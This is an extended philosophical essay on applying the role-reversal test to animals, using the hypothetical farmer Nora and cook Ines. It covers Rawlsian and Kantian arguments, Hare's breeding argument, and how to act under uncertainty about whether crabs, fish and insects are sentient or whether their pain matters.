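### Rules that protect those who can't make them

In *Animal Rights*, Rowlands keeps Rawls's social contract but hides more from the people making it. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides their class and talents. Rowlands says the reason for hiding these is that nobody has done anything to deserve them, so nobody should gain or lose by them. Since nobody has done anything to deserve being human or rational either, he argues that we should hide those facts too and choose rules as if we might turn out to be pigs.

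It may seem that we should then hide whether we can feel anything, and end up making rules for rocks. Rowlands imagines God warning him that he may come back as one. He asks whether he would be aware of anything, and on learning that he wouldn't, he sees no need to make any provision for it. Only creatures with sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, need protection, because only they have a life that he could rationally worry about having. (How to treat a creature when we can't tell whether it feels anything is a further problem.)

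Carruthers objects that Rawls's veil hides only traits that most people already agree are morally irrelevant, such as race and sex, and most people don't agree that species is one of them. Scanlon's version has no veil, so we all know we are human. Svolba (2016), in *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?*, also notes that Rowlands relies on a non-standard interpretation of the veil.

The word "undeserved" raises a further difficulty. A child has done nothing to deserve being blind, but his blindness is an excellent reason to give him books in Braille, so an undeserved feature can be relevant to how we treat somebody. Rowlands needs the narrower claim that such features shouldn't make anyone's suffering count for less, and Nora could reply that she doubts exactly that claim. Whether the veil protects pigs depends on whether it hides species, and people will want to hide species only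 if they already suspect that it doesn't matter. The number of animals also makes a large difference. Huemer puts the slaughter at about 56 billion land animals a year, against seven and a half billion people, so one of Harsanyi's observers with an equal chance of being any of them would very likely be an animal.

Christine Korsgaard starts from Kant's ethics, although Kant thought that we have no duties to animals. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) argues that he confused making a moral law with being protected by one. Suppose only men can vote, and they pass a law guaranteeing everyone free speech. A woman had no part in making it, but she can still hold a man to it when he tries to silence her. Laws against murder protect foreigners in the same way. So even though pigs can't make or follow moral laws, our moral laws might still protect them.

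Her reason for thinking that they do runs roughly as follows:

1. When we pursue what we want, we treat it as worth pursuing, and we expect other people to respect that.
2. Much of what we claim in this way, such as not being tortured, injured or hunted, we claim because we are animals, for whom these things are bad.
3. Being rational puts us in a position to make the claim, but it isn't the reason for the claim.
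4. So the reason applies equally to other animals, and a law based on it has to include them.

Nora might say that she objects only to the torture of creatures who are both animal *and* rational. That is a general description, so she hasn't made an exception for herself. But we can treat it as we treated Owen's green car, by removing one detail at a time. Suppose Nora loses her reason to dementia but can still feel pain. Presumably she doesn't now accept that somebody may then cut pieces off her without anaesthetic, so her objection to pain never depended on her being rational. This seems to be the best argument for letting animals take the other role, because it needs neither a veil nor an alien, and Nora may actually be in the reversed position one day.

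In a later book, Korsgaard calls people "active ends" and animals "passive ends". Sebo (2019) explains that active ends make the moral law together, while passive ends have rights under it. Korsgaard also says that reciprocity isn't the moral issue in our dealings with animals. Kant's test rules out a lying promise because the lie would stop working if everyone told it, but farming pigs works just as well however many people do it.

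### Which mind to imagine having

Even if animals are protected, we still have to know what to imagine when we change places with them. Southan objects that the alien story puts us in the animals' place but lets us keep our human minds. A person in Nora's crate would count the days, feel humiliated and know what the lorry was for. A sow wouldn't, so someone who imagines all this is thinking about the wrong victim. But if Nora imagines having the sow's mind as well, she may find that she has no view on some of the questions, such as whether she minds being killed next week, because pigs probably have no opinion about that.

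Thomas Nagel's paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) argues that we can't fully imagine being a bat. Bats find their way by listening for the echoes of their own shrieks. I can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in my mouth, but from that I learn only what it would be like for *me* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel still thought we could tell from bats' bodies and behaviour that they feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, even though we can't grasp the exact character of those feelings.

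To apply the role-reversal test, we need to know that something hurts an animal, but not what it is like for the animal. Rowlands draws the same distinction for the veil of ignorance. He may have no idea what it is like to be a woman, but he can suppose that he is one, learn what women want and how a rule would affect them, and choose accordingly.

Gensler's answer about the thief who robs you in your sleep also deals with the pig's lack of opinions. The test depends on what Nora is willing to accept *now* for a case in which she is the pig.

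| How Nora runs the test | Cutting off a tail | A crate too narrow to turn round in | Painless killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pig's place, with her own mind | Objects | Objects, partly out of boredom and humiliation | Objects, because she has plans |
| Predicting what she would think as the pig | Would hate it | Would probably hate it | Would have no opinion |
| Judging now what may happen to her if she is the pig | Objects | Depends on what pigs mind | Unclear |

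Pain is the easiest case, because all three ways of asking give the same answer. Southan himself accepts that human and animal pain have much in common. A piglet suffers less than Nora would because it can't dread the knife for weeks beforehand, but more because it can't tell itself that the pain will soon be over. These differences affect how much it suffers, but they don't give Nora a reason to stop objecting.

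Nora has to find out more to judge confinement. Her own horror of the crate is poor evidence, and so is her sense of what would make it bearable. She might think of warmth and food but not straw, yet a sow about to give birth has a strong urge to build a nest and goes through the motions even on bare concrete. Iris Marion Young advised asking the other person. Nora can't ask an animal, but she can let it choose. Marian Dawkins did this with hens in the 1970s and found that they preferred an outdoor run to a battery cage, though hens that had been living in cages were slower to choose it. Animals may have adaptive preferences too, so a single choice by an animal that has only known a cage doesn't prove much.

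The test is much harder to apply to painless killing. Suppose Nora keeps her pigs outdoors, and she stuns one from behind while it is eating and then kills it, so that it never knows. If she imagines being in the pig's place with her own mind, she objects for reasons the pig doesn't share, such as wanting to see her daughter grow up. If she tries to predict what she would think of the killing as the pig, there is nothing to predict. So she has to go by her present attitude to being killed as the pig. The pig loses years of food, mud and company that it would have enjoyed, and she would object to someone taking such years from her in her sleep. But the pig has made no plans for those years and may have little sense that they are coming, so perhaps it loses less than she would.

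She can't treat the lack of plans as decisive, because a newborn baby has none either. If she says the baby loses a long human future, she accepts that lost futures matter, and the pig also loses a future, though a shorter and simpler one. People who have imagined this carefully could still disagree about how much that loss counts. The test therefore supports a much firmer verdict on Nora's knife and crates than on a quick death.

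### Whether farm animals gain by existing

Hare thought that killing well-treated animals for food could be good for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ended up virtually a vegetarian, but he attributed this more to gardening than to argument. In "Why I Am Only a Demi-Vegetarian" (1993), he defended eating a little meat and being careful about where it comes from. His case builds on "Abortion and the Golden Rule" (1975), which extends the rule to things other people have already done for us.

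1. I am glad that my parents conceived me and that nobody ended the pregnancy.
2. If I should treat others as I want them to treat me, I should also treat others as I am glad that people treated me.
3. So, other things being equal, I should help to bring about lives that people will be glad to have.
4. A pig that lives well for a short time is better off than if it had never lived.
5. Farmers breed pigs only because people eat pork.
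6. So people who buy pork from farmers who treat their pigs well are doing something that benefits pigs.

The first three steps come from the abortion paper and the rest from the later one. Without "other things being equal", the third step would oblige everyone to have as many children as possible. Hare accepted some duty to have children, but thought overpopulation and the interests of existing people limit it. Gensler avoided such a duty by revising his reaction to the idea of never being conceived.

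The usual objection to Hare is that nobody is wronged by not being created. If Nora never breeds another pig, she hasn't deprived any pig of a life. Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, made this objection in 1914 against people who said that pigs should be grateful for the demand for bacon. Salt argued that someone who already exists can be glad of it, but talks nonsense if he argues as though he were still waiting to exist.

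This is a serious problem for the role-reversal test, because the test needs somebody in the other role. When Nora kills a pig, she can ask whether she accepts someone doing that to her, but when she decides not to breed one, there is no position for her to imagine being in. Hare could reply that I prefer my life to never having had one, and that I have this attitude now, which is all Gensler asks for. But being glad that somebody did something is different from objecting to their not doing it. I can be glad that my grandparents met at a dance without thinking that either of them would have wronged me by staying at home.

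Even if Hare is right that creating a happy pig benefits it, that doesn't give Nora permission to kill it. Parents who have given a child twenty good years can't justify killing him by saying he is better off than if they had never had him. Hare might answer that parents don't have children on condition that they may kill them later, whereas Nora would breed pigs only on that condition. But if aliens bred people on those terms, treated them well, and killed them painlessly at thirty, one of these people could be very glad to be alive and still object on his thirtieth birthday. If we think his objection is fair, the terms on which he was created don't override it, and Nora would have to argue instead that a pig loses less by dying than he does.

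Hare also has to count the other animals that might have existed. Growing feed for pigs takes land, and Southan points out that all farming destroys wild animals' habitats. If the pigs that would exist because people eat pork count in its favour, the hedgehogs and skylarks that could have lived on the same land count against it, at least if their lives would have been worth living.

None of this would justify how Nora farms now. The argument covers only animals whose lives are worth living, so before she could use it she would have to stop docking the piglets' tails and let the sows out of their crates.

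## When no one knows whether the other party is sentient

Nora could be sure that her pigs felt the knife. Ines, who cooks in a seafood restaurant, drops live crabs into boiling water and doesn't know whether they feel anything. She could buy a machine that stuns them with an electric shock first, but it costs money and would slow the kitchen down.

If Ines asks herself whether she would be fine with being boiled alive, she will say no, but she would also say no if she imagined being a potato with her own mind. Hare saw no point in imagining himself as a stove, but he could say this only because he already knew that stoves feel nothing. Anyone who imagines being a stove will picture a person trapped in hot iron if he keeps his own mind and nothing at all if he doesn't, and neither result is evidence about whether stoves feel anything.

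The role-reversal test therefore requires the other party to be sentient but can't show whether it is. If Ines tries to imagine being a crab and can't, she has learned little about whether crabs are sentient, since we can't fully imagine being a bat either, and bats very probably have experiences.

Robbing Gensler's sleeping victim can matter to him even though he feels nothing during the robbery, because he had wishes before he fell asleep and will wake up to find his wallet gone. A stove never has any experiences, so nothing that happens to it can ever matter to it.

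### Doubts about facts and doubts about morals

Ines is sure that it would be wrong to make a creature suffer for no good reason, but she has a factual doubt about whether crabs can suffer. Her brother Paulo, who catches the crabs, is sure that they feel pain but has a moral doubt about whether their pain matters.

*What is sentience?* similarly separates the question of whether sentient beings count morally at all from the question of what follows if they do. Even a thing that doesn't count morally can be what a duty is about. I may have a duty not to wreck a car, but I owe that duty to someone whose interests are at stake, such as the owner, not to the car.

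Some people think a creature can matter morally even if it feels nothing. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* gives the example of the Jain principle of non-violence, which covers all living beings. On that view, Ines may wrong a crab by killing it even if it has no experiences. The role-reversal test can't support this view, because a crab that feels nothing has no point of view from which to object.

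### Two ways to change places with a crab

Ines might ask, "Would I accept this if I were the crab?" To answer, she has to imagine having the crab's experiences, so the question assumes that the crab is sentient, which is what she is unsure about. She will get the same answer whether she thinks crabs are almost certainly sentient or almost certainly not.

Suppose boiling a crab does 10 units of harm if the crab is sentient and none if it isn't. Stunning it first prevents the harm but leaves the restaurant and its customers 1 unit worse off per crab. To allow for her doubt, Ines can multiply the 10 by the probability that crabs are sentient. This is a simple use of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. For each option, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.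 You then choose the option with the highest total.

| Ines's credence that crabs are sentient | Harm of boiling if she imagines being the crab | Expected harm of boiling | Cost of stunning | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | Stun |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Stun |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Boil |

If Ines puts the probability that crabs can feel at 0.2, she should stun them, even though she thinks they probably feel nothing. The Stanford entry has an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows why. A doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will help but not cure it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though one of the others is certain to be better. If Ines stuns the crabs, there is a four in five chance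 that she is wasting her money, but failing to stun crabs that can feel would be ten times as bad.

She could also ask, "If others were unsure whether *I* was sentient, how should they decide?" Guerrero (2007) asks a similar question in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*. He imagines rational visitors from another planet who can't communicate with us in any rich way. We may seem to them as pigs seem to us, and they are aware that they don't know whether we matter. He thinks we would want them to err on the side of caution, and would think they ought to.

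This version still favours caution too much, even though it doesn't assume that crabs are sentient. Ines answers knowing that she is sentient, which the visitors don't know. Everyone who can answer the question is sentient, so no answer ever represents things that aren't, such as stoves.

We can correct for this by counting everything that the visitors can't tell apart from us. Suppose they find 100 kinds of thing on Earth that look equally likely to be sentient. Sparing each kind does the visitors 1 unit of harm, and failing to spare a kind that can suffer does it 10 units. If 20 of the 100 can suffer, sparing them all does the visitors 100 units of harm and prevents 200. If only 5 can suffer, it prevents just 50. Ines would hate to be one of those five, but if she also imagines being the visitors, she has to consider the burden of 95 precautions that help nobody. She already accepts a similar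 tradeoff when she lets other people drive past her house, though one of them might kill her.

The comparison with driving is imperfect because a driver who takes a small risk every day usually harms nobody, whereas the crabs Ines cooks are either all sentient or all not. At a credence of 0.05 that they are sentient, boiling a thousand of them has an expected harm of 500 units, while stunning them imposes a burden of 1,000. But the actual harm will be either nothing or 10,000. Somebody who cares more about avoiding the worst result, like Buchak's cautious observer, could reasonably choose to stun them.

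The cost per crab also falls with volume if the machine is the main expense. A busy restaurant might pay only 0.2 units per crab, which would make stunning worthwhile at any credence above 0.02. If a precaution costs nothing, any real chance of suffering justifies it.

### What the evidence says about crabs, fish and insects

To run this calculation, Ines needs a credence that isn't just a guess. Biologists distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system's detection of something harmful. An animal that pulls away from a hot surface may have detected the heat without feeling anything, so researchers look for behaviour that is harder to explain as a reflex.

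In April 2024 three philosophers, Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, launched a statement of what they thought many researchers could agree on. According to Andrews, in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, it makes three claims:

- There is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds.
- There is at least a "realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects.
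- Where there is such a possibility, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

Andrews adds that they don't conclude that insects are obviously conscious. There were 40 initial signatories, and several hundred more people signed later.

*Background to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Andrews, Birch and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the studies behind the declaration. Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acid in a chamber they liked, and they avoided that chamber afterwards. They came to prefer a different chamber, where they had felt the effects of a local anaesthetic. Octopuses that received harmless injections did neither. Crayfish that had received electric shocks avoided the bright parts of a maze, but explored them again after researchers gave them a drug that relieves anxiety in people.

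The evidence on crabs is good by the standards of the field. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments with crustaceans that hide in dark shelters. Many leave a shelter and avoid it later if they receive a shock inside, especially if the shock is strong or repeated. They are less likely to leave when they seem to have more to lose by leaving. Animals that receive the shock outside use shelters more. A reflex alone can't explain these changes in behavior, because they last long after the shock has stopped.

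But some findings suggest that crustaceans don't feel pain. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, there is no evidence that they react to cold or to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, and morphine doesn't seem to relieve pain in them. Each study that finds signs of pain makes it more likely that they feel it, but we may never know for certain.

*Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus* notes that most scientists accept that vertebrates, which include fish, can feel pain. Some recent work tries to measure how much fish suffer. In a 2025 paper on slaughtering rainbow trout, Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Wladimir Alonso and colleagues estimated that a trout left to suffocate in air spends about 10 minutes in moderate to extreme pain, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 22 minutes. They calculated that effective electrical stunning could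 prevent between 60 and 1,200 minutes of such pain for each dollar of capital cost. These figures assume that trout are sentient, so someone who doubts it should scale them down. At a credence of 0.2, the lowest estimate would still be 12 minutes per dollar.

The insect evidence is newer and harder to interpret. In *Positive Affective Contagion in Bumble Bees* (2025), José Romero-González and colleagues found that bees were more willing to try a flower whose colour didn't make clear whether it held food after spending time with a nestmate that had just received an unexpected sugar reward. Mendl (2026), in *Shared feelings?*, regards this as evidence that emotional states can pass between bumblebees. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* describes ants with two kinds of heightened sensitivity that people with chronic pain also have. In people, allodynia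 makes harmless touch painful and hyperalgesia makes painful things hurt more. *Honeybee Sentience* describes bees as weighing harm against other goals, but treats their grooming of wounds as a protective reflex that doesn't settle whether they feel pain.

### How much behaviour can prove

The main criticism of the Declaration is that it infers experience from flexible behaviour, which can occur without experience. The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* gives the example of blindsight. People with this condition report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can avoid obstacles there and guess what objects are. Even plants and decapitated insects show some signs of learning. The critic also worries that such statements can hurt research, citing reports that claims about fish sentience have made research harder to fund.

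This is a good reason not to treat any single experiment as proof, but evidence can still change a probability. Suppose Ines starts with a credence of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. If crabs would be four times as likely to abandon a shelter in this way if they felt pain as if they didn't, seeing them do it raises her odds to 4 to 9 and her credence to about 0.31. If they would be equally likely either way, her credence stays at 0.1. The headless insects suggest that simple learning is about as likely without pain as with it. Weighing a shock against the loss of a shelter is probably better evidence, but nobody knows how much better, because nobody has a group of animals known to be unconscious to compare crabs with.

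The philosopher Ben-Yami criticizes the Declaration from the opposite side. He thinks its notion of consciousness is confused, and that the only coherent claim left is the obvious one that animals have sensations and can see and hear. This wouldn't reassure Ines, because Ben-Yami also thinks animal sentience demands a humane attitude.

Careful people who read the same studies could translate a "realistic possibility" into a credence of 0.1 or 0.9. In a 2021 report for the British government, one of the more systematic attempts to grade the evidence, Birch and colleagues checked animals against eight criteria, such as having a brain that integrates information from different senses. They were confident that true crabs met five, which they counted as strong evidence of sentience. A year later Parliament included crabs, lobsters and octopuses in its law on animal sentience. Given the evidence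 in the report, a credence as low as 0.05 is hard to defend, and Ines should probably buy the machine.

### People whose experiences doctors doubted

Experts have sometimes been much too confident that another being was not sentient. Until the late 1980s, many doctors operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic. Jeffrey Lawson, who was born prematurely in Washington in 1985, had heart surgery under a drug that paralysed him but did nothing for pain. His mother learned of this only after his death. Many doctors thought that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain, and treated crying and flinching as reflexes. They also feared that anaesthetics might kill such small babies.

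In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand, Wolfgang Sippell and Albert Aynsley-Green reported a trial with 16 premature babies who needed heart surgery. All received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The other eight had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications afterwards. In 1992 Anand and Paul Hickey compared lighter and deeper anaesthesia in 45 newborns having heart operations. Four of the 15 babies given lighter anaesthesia died, and none of the 30 given deeper anaesthesia did.

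A surge of stress hormones doesn't prove that a baby feels pain. But the doctors had also been wrong about the downsides of the precaution, which turned out to help the babies whether or not they felt pain. A surgeon in 1975 could have multiplied harm by probability correctly and still been wrong, because few people had properly studied the question on which both numbers depended.

The other example is patients who appear unconscious after a brain injury. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman whose doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, in which patients are awake but show no sign of awareness. When the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then walking through her house, her brain activity looked like that of healthy volunteers doing the same. Martin Monti and colleagues repeated this in 2010 with 54 patients, and five could change their brain activity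 when asked. One of the five answered yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and his house for the other.

The largest study so far, by Yelena Bodien and colleagues in 2024, included 241 people who showed no visible response to spoken instructions. Brain scans or recordings of electrical activity showed that 60 of them, or 25 per cent, were following the instructions in their heads. Only 38 per cent of the 112 patients who *could* respond visibly passed the same tests, so the method misses most of the people it should find. If it missed unresponsive patients at the same rate, about 65 per cent of them would be aware, but nobody knows whether the rates are the same.

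In both cases, assuming that the patients were sentient would have served them well. But we had better reason to expect sentience in them than in crabs, because everyone knew that human brains produce experiences, and the unresponsive patients had been conscious before their injuries. These cases are also well known because the doubters turned out to be wrong, so we can't infer from them how often such doubts are right.

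### Rules for acting on a doubt

Ines's table uses a rule that Sebo defends in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018). He compares three ways of treating a creature that may be sentient. We could treat it as though it isn't, treat it as though it is, or multiply the chance that it is by the moral value it would have if it were. He rejects the first. The second gives the same results as imagining that you are the crab, and the third takes the doubt into account.

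The third rule needs an estimate of how much the creature can suffer, as well as the chance that it can suffer at all. Researchers led by Bob Fischer at Rethink Priorities estimated various animals' *welfare ranges*, meaning the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel, as a share of the human range. Their middle estimates were 0.515 for pigs, 0.071 for bees and 0.023 for crabs. If boiling a person does 100 units of harm, and boiling brings a crab as close to the worst it can feel as it brings a person, then boiling a crab does about 2.3 units. Ines shouldn't multiply this by 0.2, because the estimates already include the chance that the animal feels nothing.

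The researchers' range for crabs runs from 0 to 0.414, so the harm could be anywhere from 0 to about 41 units. Because the range extends much further above 2.3 than below it, the average is probably higher than 2.3, and an expected-value calculation needs the average. The estimates also assume that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. They are more useful for showing that a crab's suffering could easily outweigh the cost of stunning than for measuring by how much.

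Expected value can give strange results when the probabilities are tiny and the numbers of animals are huge. Suppose a farm kills a billion fly larvae, each with a one in a thousand chance of being sentient, and killing a sentient larva does 0.01 units of harm. The expected harm is 10,000 units, as much as boiling a thousand crabs that certainly feel it. Some philosophers avoid such results by ignoring very small probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any cut-off seems arbitrary. The total deserves attention if the one in a thousand figure reflects evidence about larvae. But if someone chose it only because zero sounded dogmatic, they could as easily have chosen one in a million, which would make the total a thousand times smaller.

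Birch doesn't rely on such numbers. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient and helps us identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He says we must then consider which precautions would be proportionate to those risks, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to decide. A precaution should be permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how we treat similar risks.

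Crabs are candidates for sentience on this view, and stunning them looks proportionate. Birch's approach avoids false precision, and it doesn't oblige anyone to act on a one-in-a-million chance. But a panel can't easily decide whether a stunning machine is proportionate without some idea of how likely crabs are to suffer and how badly, so its members will probably make a rough version of Ines's calculation in their heads. Their judgment may also be biased if they enjoy eating crab, and crabs can't object to the result.

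Guerrero's rule is stricter. If you know that you don't know whether a living organism has significant moral status, you are blameworthy for killing it unless you believe that something of substantial moral importance compels you to. His example is Douglas, who thinks hard about whether it would be wrong to kill a pig for dinner, can't decide, and kills it because he likes the taste, though he has plenty of other things to eat. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame even if pigs turn out not to have significant moral status, just as someone who demolishes a house without checking whether anyone is inside is to blame even if it was empty.

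Under this rule, stunning the crabs first wouldn't excuse Ines, because she would still kill them. The rule also ignores how strong her doubt is. Guerrero considers a woman who is 95 per cent sure that trees don't have significant moral status, and who seems to break the rule whenever she uses paper. One repair he discusses is to apply the rule only to people who are less than 80 per cent sure. If Ines thinks a crab has moral status only if it is sentient, a credence of 0.2 that it is sentient makes her exactly 80 per cent sure that it has no moral status. The repaired rule would then let her boil it, though the expected harm is twice the cost of stunning. Any cut-off will create cases like this, and Guerrero acknowledges that it is hard to know where to set one.

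### Doubt about whether a crab's pain matters

Paulo already believes that crabs feel pain, so reading about them can't settle his doubt about whether their pain matters morally. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it does. If he treats this like any other probability, boiling has an expected moral harm of 3 units and he should support stunning. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) applies the same reasoning to killing animals for food. The killing may be more likely than not to be permissible, but if it is wrong, it is seriously wrong, and no comparable moral gain offsets that risk.

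Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, defends a moderate version, on which the chance of doing wrong gives us a reason that other considerations can outweigh. He lists five things to consider:

- how likely the act is to be wrong;
- how wrong it would be;
- what it would cost the agent to avoid it;
- how far the agent is responsible for facing the choice;
- whether avoiding the act carries moral risks too.

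For Paulo, nearly all of these factors favour stunning. It is cheap, he chose to catch crabs for a living, and hardly anyone thinks stunning them is wrong. Moller is more cautious about turning moral doubts into law, because lawmakers impose the burden on other people, which may itself be wrong. This concern matters less when the burden is small. Switzerland, Norway, Austria and New Zealand have all banned boiling lobsters alive.

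Moller cites John Newton, the English slave trader who later campaigned against the trade, to show that moral mistakes are a real danger even for people who know the facts. Newton had seen how traders treated the people on their ships, including the rapes, long before he thought the trade was wrong. He learned no new facts about it that would explain his change of mind.

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, agrees that factual doubt should have this effect but denies that moral doubt should. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is fairly sure it holds syrup, but it might hold arsenic, so using it would be seriously wrong. Martha is deciding whether to eat steak. She has concluded that this is permissible, though she isn't certain, and the example assumes she is right. Weatherson thinks she may go ahead. He can accept Ines's whole calculation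 because her doubt is factual, like Carla's, whereas Paulo's is moral, like Martha's.

One of Weatherson's arguments is against the principle that it is wrong to do what *might* be wrong when you have a safe alternative. Suppose Martha believes this principle and is almost sure eating meat is permissible. Since eating meat might be wrong and vegetables are safe, she must conclude that eating meat *is* wrong. But then she can't be almost sure it is permissible. So nobody who accepts the principle and knows what she believes can be in doubt about such cases, which is absurd.

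That refutes the simple principle, but it doesn't affect Moller, who says only that the risk gives Martha a reason. It doesn't affect Guerrero either, because he calls the risk-taker blameworthy but leaves open whether the act itself is wrong.

Weatherson's main argument is about motives. A good person dives into a river because a child is drowning, not because it is the right thing to do. If Martha has no direct concern for the cow and turns down the steak only because eating it might be wrong, she cares about "morality" as such, which Weatherson regards as a kind of fetish. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies that people who act on moral doubts must have this motive, and that it would be bad if they did. He adds that whether someone's motive is admirable doesn't settle what she ought to do.

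Another problem is how to compare different moral views on one scale. Paulo can do this fairly easily because the cost of stunning matters on both views he is considering, so he can measure everything else against it. It would be much harder if he also gave some credence to an absolute ban on killing living things, since such a ban can't be expressed as a number of units.

Weatherson and Moller can both condemn Newton, because on Weatherson's view a person who does something terrible isn't excused by believing it was fine. They disagree about people like Martha, who take a moral risk and happen to be right. But Paulo can't tell whether he is like Martha or Newton. If he follows Weatherson, he should act on the true view about crabs' pain, but he doesn't know which view that is.

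He can ask how visitors from another planet should treat us if they knew that we suffered and thought there was a 0.3 chance that it mattered. We would have to allow for the 0.7 chance that it didn't, and for the burden of sparing us. But if boiling us did 10 units of harm and stunning us burdened them by 1 unit, we would have a fair complaint if they didn't stun us. A visitor who stunned us for that reason might simply be worried about what he was doing to us, rather than making a fetish of morality.
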